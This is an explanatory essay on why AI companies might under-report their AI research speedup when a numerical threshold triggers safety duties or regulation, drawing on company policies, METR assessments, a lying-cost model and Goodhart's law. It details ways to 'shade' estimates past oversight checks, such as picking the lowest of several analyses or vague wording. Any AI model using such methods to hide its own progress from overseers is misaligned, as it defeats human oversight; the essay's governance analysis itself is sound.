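# Incentives to under-report AI research speedup when a number triggers regulation

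## How AI research speedup is measured and used as a trigger

Companies that build large AI models now use those models to write code, run experiments and analyse results when building the next ones. AI research speedup is how much this help speeds up AI progress. People usually express it as a multiple, which is the pace of progress with AI assistance divided by the pace in a stated baseline. A multiple of 2 means progress is twice as fast as in the baseline. The baseline can be an earlier period, such as the years when AI tools were of little use to researchers, or an estimate of how fast the same company would be moving today without those tools.

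The multiple matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test a model, protect it from theft or notice that it behaves badly, and because each better model may speed up work on its successor. Some leading companies have therefore written safety policies that give them extra duties if the speedup is high enough. Such a rule is a numerical trigger if it specifies a value for the speedup. The companies that would take on these duties calculate their own multiples, largely from internal data.

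### Labour uplift and overall speedup

Labour uplift is how much more research work staff do with AI. It is easy to confuse with the speedup in overall AI progress, but it is normally larger, and the difference has several sources.

Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor, partly because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, half spent on code and half on choosing what to try, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project takes about 56 hours, and the researcher finishes projects about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the rate. The same limit came up in the discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a researcher who examined Anthropic's figures for code output. A participant described testing more product ideas than before, at lower cost, while finding good ones about as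 often. Code output can therefore rise a great deal with little change in what the code achieves. Kwa notes that colleagues disagree with his modelling assumptions, so how much less research speeds up than code output is open to argument.

Researchers who work faster still need computers to run their experiments. A simple model treats the pace of research as labour raised to the power *a*, multiplied by computing power raised to the power 1 − *a*. If computing power stays the same, a fourfold labour uplift doubles the pace when *a* is 0.5, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 when *a* is 0.3. These values are illustrative, and economists disagree on the true one. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) list shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work among the factors that could dampen acceleration, though they think at least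 some speedup is plausible.

AI progress has sources other than research labour. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety policy, gives an example in which computing power grows threefold in the baseline year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. Because growth compounds, the result is 81-fold growth (9 × 9), not 18-fold. The speedup multiple is the logarithm of the actual yearly growth divided by the logarithm of the baseline yearly growth.

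In this example, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic improvement before overall progress doubled. If AI only doubled the pace of algorithmic improvement, algorithms would become nine times as efficient in a year instead of three, while computing power still grew threefold. Total growth would be 27-fold instead of ninefold, which makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast (log 27 / log 9).

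The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy described AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubled progress in AI capabilities or doubled researcher productivity. In April, Anthropic amended the text to specify capabilities, so doubled researcher productivity does not by itself reach the threshold.

### The main kinds of evidence

The easiest way to estimate the effect of AI is to ask the people who use it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 employees from the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as with no AI, though the company expects the true uplift was somewhat lower. Evaluators tend to distrust staff surveys. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models and reviews companies' risk assessments,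 found that a survey in an earlier Anthropic report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, as well as its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

Controlled experiments measure speedup without relying on opinion. Researchers randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, then compare the times or results. Random assignment isolates the effect of the tools, at least on the tasks in the experiment. But Chan and colleagues rate these trials as requiring significantly more effort than surveys or tests of the models alone, and a trial that lasts hours or days can provide little evidence about a year of research at a large company.

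Output counts come directly from company records. By Anthropic's count, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. OpenAI has published a similar figure. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's AI agents do three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers.

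A capability index combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. Examples are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, and Anthropic's internal version (AECI). Analysts plot the scores against release dates and compare the recent slope with an earlier one. They can make the same comparison with other measures of capability. According to Anthropic, the length of task that models can reliably complete alone used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four, which is about 1.75 times as fast.

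That 1.75 measures overall progress, which surveys, experiments and output counts do not, but it doesn't show what caused the progress. Models may be improving faster because AI is doing the research, or because the companies have bought more chips and hired more people. Judging how much of a faster pace is due to AI is called attribution. Surveys and experiments provide evidence about AI's contribution, so anyone who wants a speedup multiple has to use assumptions to combine that evidence with an index of overall progress.

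### The triggers in company policies

Anthropic has the plainest numerical trigger. Version 3.4 of its policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. There are two ways to meet the policy's threshold for automated research and development. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.

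The other is what the policy calls "dramatic acceleration". For this to apply, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, so that a continuing trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

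Applying that single number takes considerable judgement. The words "expect" and "plausible" make the threshold easier to reach, since Anthropic need not wait for proof, while the double baseline makes it harder, since the faster of the two rates applies. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic said in a securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold based on expected, not observed, progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that models from July had already crossed it.

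Anthropic can continue development after crossing the threshold, but it plans at that level to log all critical AI development activity and search the logs for threats, run ambitious security projects, and publish risk reports subject to outside review. The firmest duty applies when a risk report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. At least one external reviewer must then receive a nearly complete version and publish comments on it. The consequences could be much more burdensome if Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. In that case, it commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

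Anthropic's own experts carry out the assessment and draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, give final approval and decide what the report means for development. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and the public gets a redacted version. The Trust can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Even so, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment of the February version by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

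OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, defines two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This describes labour uplift but gives no figure for it. The Critical level is fully automated AI research, and OpenAI gives two signs of it. One is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is a fivefold speedup sustained for several months, in which a whole generation of model improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

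Seven months at five times the old pace would amount to almost three years of progress at the old pace. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, objects on this ground that the Critical level comes into force too late. It also objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement precisely enough to be measured, or said how many months "several" is. The objection about timing, unlike the one about measurement, depends on how much weight OpenAI gives to the other sign, the superhuman research agent, which could appear before any sustained acceleration.

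OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's own staff test the models. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. The public learns the result mainly from the system card, the document that accompanies a new model. According to the same critique, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card that no external evaluator had examined.

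These levels may soon change. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it would revise the framework to reflect the capabilities of future models. Two weeks later it was still applying the existing framework, under which its *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind comes close to a speedup trigger but doesn't name a value. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reached the acceleration level for machine-learning research when its use had made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. A separate automation level covered models that could do all the work of a Google research team at roughly comparable cost. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, keeps critical levels for machine-learning research and groups them with the risk of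 misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. The update also introduced lower "tracked" levels in some areas (Google DeepMind, 2025), but the one in this part of the framework concerns stealth and situational awareness, not the pace of research.

Google DeepMind decides internally what counts under a vague word like "substantially". Earlier versions of the framework assigned internal councils to approve the response, and the company said it would aim to inform governments if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Version 3.1 added a section on governance, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, calls that section thin and finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

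### Whether any law uses a speedup multiple

No law in force uses a speedup multiple as a trigger, and published accounts of the US federal bills of late 2026 don't describe one either. Legislators who wanted a numerical trigger have mostly chosen a quantity that is easier to count, such as training compute. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵.

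Companies have so far kept their own thresholds separate from those set by law, although California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic deals with legally defined thresholds in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. The framework has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, but no separate tier for self-improvement.

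Nobody can yet observe how a company reports its AI research speedup when a regulator's decision depends on that number. The argument that such a rule would encourage under-reporting therefore has to rest on how companies apply their own thresholds, and on what happened in other fields where regulators attached duties to a number that the regulated party supplied.

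## What shading is and why a threshold rewards it

Shading means choosing among defensible methods, or wording a result, so that the reported number falls on the preferred side of a trigger. A method is defensible if a competent analyst with no stake in the outcome might have chosen it. A number is shaded if the company would have used another method, or described the result differently, had the same method put the number on the other side of the trigger. This test does not depend on intent, so a company can shade a number without planning to.

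Shading is only possible when honest analysts could disagree about whether a company is over the threshold. If every defensible method gave a multiple between 2.4 and 2.6, choosing among them could not bring a company under a threshold of 2. Estimates of AI research speedup are much less precise. Most of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic in October 2026 judged that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team was not unanimous. The team said that a multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it, and a trigger at 2 is well inside that range.

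### Other reasons for a low number

Many errors have nothing to do with a trigger. For example, METR criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report, but those weaknesses could have pushed the answer either way. In the same review, METR objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. This omission makes the risk look smaller, but a reader cannot tell from it alone whether the company overlooked the possibility or preferred not to discuss it.

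Fabrication means reporting a number that no defensible method produces, such as one calculated from altered test scores. An auditor who repeats the calculation from the original data can expose a fabricated number but would confirm a shaded one, because the data and arithmetic behind a shaded number are sound.

Withholding is different again. Kartik et al. (2007), who study communication between people whose interests conflict, describe deception as creating false beliefs and exploiting them. They contrast it with keeping information private, as a poker player does when bluffing, which leaves the other side with a vague belief but not a false one. A company withholds information if it publishes no multiple at all, or if it publishes a conclusion and removes the evidence for it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could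 state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Publishing one of several analyses is a mixed case, because the company withholds the other results and readers who assume it ran only one analysis end up with a false belief.

A company can also change the threshold instead of the number it reports. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to do this, or to find some other way around a threshold, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. Mowshowitz also expects them to treat an obviously risky model as over the threshold even when it technically isn't. Anyone can spot an amendment to a published policy by comparing the new text with the old, but the reinterpretation of a vague term is harder to see. A company shades its result if it decides what "substantially faster" means only after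 calculating its multiple, and picks the reading that keeps it under the threshold.

Finally, a company might stay under the line by using less AI. If it stops its researchers from using its best model, the true multiple falls and a low reported number is accurate. Whoever wrote the rule may welcome this, since slower progress leaves more time for safety work. Restricting the model only during the measurement window would be different, because the number would be correct for those dates but the company would have chosen or arranged them to get it.

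### Three hard cases

Suppose a team runs five sound analyses, which give multiples of 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.4, and reports 1.8. If it chose 1.8 because that was the only result under 2, it is shading, even though the analysis is sound. If the team had a good reason to prefer that analysis, such as better data, it would have reported the same analysis even if the result had been 2.4.

Two variations are harder to judge. If the team publishes all five results and puts 1.8 in the headline, a careful reader can correct for the selection, though many people will only see the headline. If the team promised in advance to report the lowest of the five, it did not choose 1.8 after seeing the results. But if the company made that promise with the trigger in mind, all its later reports would be biased too.

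A company can also shade its wording. Suppose its best estimate is 1.97 and it writes that its speedup is "below 2". That describes the estimate correctly, but the true speedup may be higher. If the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is about a 46% chance that the true multiple is 2 or more, so "about 2" would inform readers better. We can test for shading by asking what the company would have written if its estimate had been 2.03. If the answer is "about 2" rather than "above 2", the company is using precise language below the threshold and vague language above it.

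A company with an estimate of 1.97 can have innocent reasons for writing "below 2". A rule may demand a yes or a no, and 1.97 is less than 2. The company may also have grounds for thinking its estimate is too high. The 1.97 figure is real, and METR calculated it from one indicator in a private Anthropic report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its own central estimate, also just under 2, was more likely too high than too low.

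In the last case, a company adopts a better method that happens to lower the number. Improving a method is not shading, and a rule that discouraged it would do harm. The test is whether the company would have made the same change if the new method had raised the number. Outsiders can look for some signs of this, such as whether the company recalculates its old figures with the new method and whether its past corrections have gone in both directions.

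A series of real improvements can still produce a biased result. Suppose an analysis has six flaws, three that each add 0.1 to the multiple and three that each subtract 0.1. The flaws cancel out, and the analysis gives the correct answer of 2.1. The team dislikes this number, looks for reasons it might be too high, and fixes the three flaws that inflate it, which lowers the answer to 1.8. The result is now less accurate because the team stopped looking for flaws once it liked the answer. This is shading by the test above, even though each correction was right and the team could defend any of them to an expert.

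### The argument that a trigger causes shading

The argument has four premises, each open to objection: crossing the line hurts the company, the company controls the method, outsiders cannot easily check its choices, and shading hurts the company less than crossing would. If all four are true, a company that follows its own interests will shade whenever its number is close enough to the line.

Crossing a threshold may not have serious consequences for a company. Under Anthropic's policy, crossing mostly brings extra logging, security work and reporting, and it delays development only if the company also has a clear lead. A company can also rewrite a trigger it wrote itself, so the worst consequence should be little more than the embarrassment of amending it. This is a good reason to doubt that voluntary triggers create strong pressure, but it applies less to a trigger in law, which the company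 could not change and which might impose a pause. Crossing even a voluntary trigger can bring publicity that some companies would rather avoid. When METR published its finding about Anthropic, the headline of the AP (2026) report placed the acceleration "amid slowdown calls".

The company also doesn't fully control the method. A rule can specify the baseline, the index and the number of model generations, as Anthropic's partly does, or an outside evaluator can do the analysis. Brinsa reports that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, although the evidence came from Anthropic. But it is difficult to write a rule that removes every choice, and one remaining choice may be enough to shade the result. Suppose a rule counts only the acceleration due to AI, and overall progress is 2.2 times as fast as before. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the multiple due to AI is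 1.96. If AI is responsible for 90%, it is 2.08. METR tentatively estimated the share at about 80% for Anthropic, with a lot of uncertainty, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on it. A company in this position could defend either percentage.

Outsiders can check a reported speedup against their own estimates from released models, but those estimates may miss the most recent progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that anyone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated multiple from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

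METR's assessment shows that outsiders can get much further than this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks studying benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 people. That is a serious objection to the premise, at least for a company that agrees to be examined. But the assessment also had serious limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR said that because of the redactions, readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic explained that the missing details could help other developers speed up, which is plausible and would apply just as much to a company with nothing to hide. The faster AI is improving research, the more valuable those details are to competitors, so the companies closest to a trigger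 may have the best reasons to keep their evidence private.

A company that controls publication does not necessarily use that control to change conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that allowed Anthropic to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions.

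Even with better access, an evaluator can see only what a company did, while shading depends on what the company would have done if the result had been different. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to combine it. When experts who have seen the evidence disagree, a low estimate from the company is weak evidence of shading.

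The remaining premise, that shading has smaller drawbacks than crossing the threshold, depends on what deters misreporting. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) describes three deterrents. Someone may discover the truth and impose a penalty, as with random tax audits. Falsifying information takes effort, as when a manager spends time "cooking the numbers". And people dislike lying, even when nothing will happen to them if they do. Shading avoids much of this because auditors who check the arithmetic find nothing false, running another analysis takes little effort, and staff who would refuse to invent a figure may be comfortable with a reasonable method that gives a convenient answer.

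The objection is that shading can also hurt the company. Colleagues who preferred another method may complain, inside the company or outside it, and at Anthropic many of them can read the unredacted risk report. A company that reports a speedup of 1.9 for a year and then has to admit to 3 will lose credibility with the people it most needs to convince. It may also mislead its own executives, who may use the same number to decide how much security they need. These risks are small for a slight adjustment but grow quickly with its size, because larger adjustments require methods that fewer experts would accept.

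### A model with lying costs

Kartik's paper models this situation in general terms. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message about it. The sender can misstate the truth but takes a loss for doing so, and each further step away from the truth adds a larger loss than the last. A simple version of this idea shows how far from a trigger a sender might still shade a reported number.

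Let *C* be the cost of crossing a trigger at 2, and let the cost of lowering a report by an amount *d* be *kd*²/2, where *k* measures how hard it is to misreport. A company whose true multiple is above 2 has to lower its report by the whole difference to get under the line, since a smaller change costs something and gains nothing. It will do this if the cost is less than the cost of crossing:

*kd*²/2 < *C*, which means *d* < √(2*C*/*k*)

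Suppose that *C* is 10 and *k* is 500, both in millions of dollars. Then √(20/500) is 0.2, so a company will report a number just under 2 if its true multiple is anywhere from 2.0 to 2.2. At 2.1, the adjustment costs 2.5 million dollars and saves 10 million. At 2.3, it would cost 22.5 million, so the company prefers to report the truth and bear the 10 million dollar cost. As a result, no reports fall between 2.0 and 2.2, and extra reports pile up just below 2. Economists call this pattern bunching and look for it in real data.

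Because of the square root, making the consequences of crossing four times as severe doubles the range of true values that companies shade, which then runs from 2.0 to 2.4. A stricter rule therefore makes the reported numbers near the threshold less reliable unless checking also improves. To bring the range back to 0.2, *k* would have to rise fourfold as well. If *C* stayed at 10, the same increase in *k* would cut the range to 0.1.

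This example borrows Kartik's lying costs, but in Kartik's model the sender wants to seem higher than the truth, there is no threshold, and the receiver is free to interpret the message. Nearly every sender exaggerates, but the receiver expects this and adjusts for it, so the exaggeration does not systematically fool anyone. A sender who told the truth would be underestimated, because the receiver would discount that message too. Messages come close to the truth as lying costs become very high. When those costs are very low, senders make extremely inflated claims, and many of them become impossible to tell apart.

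A regulator who knew the values of *C* and *k* could make a similar adjustment by setting the trigger at 1.8 to catch companies at 2. Companies between 1.8 and 2.0 would shade below the new trigger, and those above 2.0 would not find shading worthwhile. But a company that never shades and has a true multiple of 1.9 would now trigger regulation meant for companies at 2. Honest companies would be worse off because the regulator expects others to shade, much as honest reporters are in Kartik's model. In practice, nobody knows *C* or *k*, and *k* probably varies from one company to another.

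### Selecting a low number without a false figure

In the model, a company incurs a cost when it lowers its report by 0.2, but choosing among several analyses can achieve the same reduction at very little cost.

Suppose that a team makes five independent estimates of a true multiple of 2.1. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average, and has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single estimate will be below 2 about 37% of the time. The chance that all five are 2 or higher is 0.63 multiplied by itself five times, or about 10%, so at least one of them will be below 2 about 90% of the time. The expected value of the lowest of five is 1.16 standard deviations below the centre:

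2.1 − 1.16 × 0.3 ≈ 1.75

A company that always reported its lowest estimate would therefore publish about 1.75 on average. Even with only two estimates to choose from, it would publish about 1.93 on average.

The effect is usually smaller in practice, because the analyses are not independent. A team normally applies its five methods to the same models and test scores. If the scores happen to be too high, all five estimates will tend to be too high, and choosing among them doesn't remove that shared error. The team can gain only from the differences between the estimates. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of ρ, the gap between the centre and the expected lowest value is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

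| Correlation between estimates | Expected lowest of five |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.85 |
| 0.8 | 1.94 |
| 0.9 | 1.99 |

With a correlation above roughly 0.92, the lowest of the five estimates would average more than 2. Selection can still matter near this level, because at a correlation of 0.9 the lowest estimate falls below 2 about half the time, compared with 37% for a single estimate.

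Even with the same data, estimates may not be highly correlated, because methods can differ in their assumptions. METR's main analysis of Anthropic's capability index gave a multiple of about 1.9. When the evaluators changed their assumption about how difficulty is distributed across test tasks, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also fell to 1.4 when they included models from other companies, according to Lorica. METR published this range, but a company that ran the same analyses and published only one could have reported a multiple above or below 2.

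The company probably could not have reported a speedup of 1.1 without being challenged. Readers would have compared that figure with other signs of progress and asked why the company had chosen such an unusual assumption. A figure like 1.8 would have raised fewer questions and still been below the threshold.

### Reasons to report a high number

So far the company has wanted its number to be low. AI companies also have strong reasons to want a high one.

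The most obvious pressure to report a high number is money. Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public rest partly on the idea that AI will improve AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's securities filing as making that idea the core of the business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. For an investor who accepts that plan, a multiple of 2 is evidence that it is working and 1.2 is a disappointment. This pressure is limited because a company that exaggerates to investors can face legal claims, and some investors will worry about the regulation that a high number might bring.

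A high multiple might also attract researchers who want the best tools or want to be where the most important work is happening. This seems likely but is harder to show than the effect on investors.

Some companies want limits on the whole industry, and a high number helps them make the case. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies in September 2026 to slow down, arguing that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company has said that most of this slowing must apply to everyone and that it will not do it alone. Such a company has a reason to publicise a high multiple as evidence that limits are urgent, but it might resist a number that triggers limits on itself while its competitors carry on.

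Honest error can also push estimates up. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A company can also select for a high number as easily as for a low one. If it made five independent estimates centred on 2.1 and reported the highest, the reported figure would average about 2.45.

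The lying-cost model can include both kinds of pressure. Let each extra unit of reported speedup be worth an amount *b* to the company, whatever the trigger does. With no trigger, the company would then exaggerate by *b*/*k*, because beyond that point the cost of further exaggeration is greater than the benefit. With a trigger, the company lowers its report to just under the line only if its true multiple exceeds 2 by less than

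√(2*C*/*k*) − *b*/*k*

If *C* stays at 10, *k* stays at 500 and *b* is 50, an extra 0.1 on the reported multiple is worth 5 million dollars. Companies whose true multiple is below 1.9 now overstate it by 0.1. Those between 2.0 and 2.1 understate it, reporting just under 2 to stay below the line. Those above 2.1 cross the line and also overstate by 0.1, because they have already accepted the cost of crossing and a higher number still impresses investors. Companies between 1.9 and 2.0 also report just under 2, but they are overstating their multiple, by less than they would have without the trigger. Many reports just under 2 would therefore not prove that all those companies were under-reporting.

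If *b* rises to 100, the expression equals zero and no company understates its multiple. The trigger still creates pressure to under-report, but the benefits of a high number outweigh it for every company that is truly above the line.

Under-reporting is most likely when a company is close to the threshold, the consequences of crossing it are heavy and apply to that company alone, and the number goes mainly to a regulator. A company far below the threshold gains nothing by under-reporting, and one far above it may find it too hard to produce a believable number below it. Over-reporting is more likely when crossing has few consequences, or when the main audience is investors or politicians considering rules for the whole industry. These incentives can change quickly, for example in the months around a share sale.

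A company may not have to choose, because it can report different quantities to different people. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI might have to make researchers about ten times as productive to double the overall pace of progress, though the figure is very uncertain. If that is roughly correct, a company could truthfully tell investors that its researchers are working nine times as fast and tell a regulator that progress has not yet doubled. These statements would seem contradictory only to someone who didn't know the difference between labour uplift and overall speedup, but each would give its audience incomplete information.

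### Shading without intent

A threshold can bias a report even if no one compares the consequences of crossing it with those of shading the number. The bias can come from motivated reasoning, the tendency to examine unwelcome conclusions more critically than welcome ones. A team that finds a multiple of 2.1, above the threshold, just before a release knows that the result will cause trouble. The team will naturally check the work again, and nobody would call that dishonest. A team that finds 1.9 has less reason to check and a deadline to meet.

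The statistics are the same as for deliberate selection. Suppose that the team runs one analysis, stops if the result is below 2, and otherwise tries another method, up to a maximum of five. If the estimates are independent and centred on 2.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the team will get a number below 2 about 90% of the time. Nobody compares five results and chooses the lowest. The team runs each new analysis because it has real doubts about the last one, and the final report describes a sound method that the team sincerely believes in.

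Mowshowitz thinks companies should expect such rationalisations when they are rushing to release a model, and should honour their thresholds even when a particular crossing seems not to count. This is a commentator's judgement, not a measurement of how often companies rationalise. Motivated reasoning can also raise estimates. For example, staff who believe their work is about to transform the world would find a multiple of 1.2 hard to accept.

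Aversion to lying does not restrain people who don't think they are lying, and the threat of a penalty for deception has little effect on them. So the part of *k* that comes from conscience and fear of penalties may be close to zero when everyone involved is honest. The remaining restraint is that the team has to defend its method to people who did not want the answer the team wanted.

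## What happens to reported numbers when rules depend on them

Governments have attached consequences to self-reported numbers for decades, in fields from employment law to air quality. Two social scientists described in the 1970s how numbers can become distorted when consequences depend on them, and researchers have since checked some of the numbers reported to governments for this problem.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart discussed the new practice of setting targets for the money supply. Central banks had adopted these targets because money seemed to have a stable relationship with the rest of the economy. That relationship then broke down, and it seemed to break down most for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure "for control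 purposes". According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, Goodhart considered this a throwaway remark. People now call it Goodhart's law and apply it to almost any measure that becomes less reliable once decisions depend on it.

The psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view by studying how governments evaluate social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he proposed two "pessimistic laws": the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

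Some cities judged their police by the share of crimes they solved, and this target affected both the reported number and how the justice system worked. Officers could raise the share by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which changed the number but not the policing. They could also persuade a burglar to confess to other unsolved burglaries in return for a lighter sentence, so a burglar who confessed to more crimes could receive less punishment.

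Campbell admitted that most of the evidence was anecdotal. In one anecdote, officials in Chicago guarded elections with elaborate precautions and the census with very few. But Campbell trusted the census more, because jobs, money and power had long depended on votes and almost nothing had depended on the census. If the same is true of AI, companies' current estimates of research speedup may be more reliable than the ones they would produce if those estimates could trigger regulation.

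### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that often occur together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. If a measure equals the true quantity plus random noise, selecting cases by the measure also selects for the noise. Suppose that the true speedup multiples of AI companies are normally distributed around 2.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that honest measurement adds an error with the same standard deviation. A regulator exempts every company that reports less than 2. A company that reports 1.9 has an expected true multiple of 2.05, halfway between its report and the average, because its low figure is probably due in part to a downward error. The regulator will therefore exempt some companies whose true multiples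 are above 2, even though every company reported honestly.

*Embedded Agency* says this variant seems the easiest to overcome, because a regulator who knows the size of the errors can correct for them, as in the calculation above. But the correction depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors weaken a measure only slightly. If very large errors are common enough, the highest values of the measure can go with lower values of the true quantity. By the same reasoning, an extremely low speedup estimate may be stronger evidence of a broken analysis than of slow research.

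Extremal Goodhart happens when a relationship that held for ordinary values fails for extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A benchmark can also read too low when models approach its maximum score. Suppose the top score on a 100-point test used to rise 20 points a year and began this year at 80. If progress has doubled, the score should rise 40 points, but it can rise only 20, so the measured multiple is 1. A regulator who exempted companies with low multiples would then exempt those whose models had reached the maximum score. Adding harder tests solves this only until models reach the maximum on those too.

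In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose companies progress faster when AI writes more of their code, and a regulator therefore limits AI to writing half of all new code. If the faster progress came from AI's help in designing experiments, research will continue at nearly the same pace. The share of code written by AI will also stop being a useful warning sign, because every leading company will report about 50%.

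Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant put Campbell's law in this category, and shading belongs there too. Suppose a company knows that the regulator's capability index consists mostly of coding and mathematics tests. It could put less effort into those skills and more into skills the index leaves out, such as choosing which experiments to run. Its measured multiple might fall from 2.1 to 1.8 with no slowdown in its research. More precise measurement would not help here as it does with random error, because the company's test scores are accurate.

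### Changing the report or changing the research

The company in the last example reorganised its research so that the measured part looked slower. A company can also report a lower number without changing its research, by picking the lowest result from five analyses.

A company normally loses more by reorganising its research than by shading its report, because it gives up some progress in coding and mathematics, which its customers may want. But reorganisation can be harder to criticise, since companies often change their research priorities for good reasons. Shading a report doesn't change how risky the research is, while reorganisation could make it riskier, by moving effort to skills that nobody is tracking, or safer, if the company really does slow down.

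Researchers cannot distinguish between these possibilities from the reported number alone. They also need a measure of the same activity from a source the company or official did not control, and in some of the following cases they found one.

### Bunching just inside a threshold

Researchers usually look for bunching, the pile-up of reports just inside a threshold, by counting the reports at each value. Companies with 49 employees are much like companies with 50, so if companies report honestly, the number of companies should change smoothly from one size to the next.

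Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found that unusually few US companies reported small losses and unusually many reported small profits. Small decreases in earnings were also unusually rare, and small increases unusually common. A company takes on no special legal duty when it makes a small loss, so a threshold may distort reports even when it matters mainly to investors and managers. A voluntary AI trigger might therefore affect reports too.

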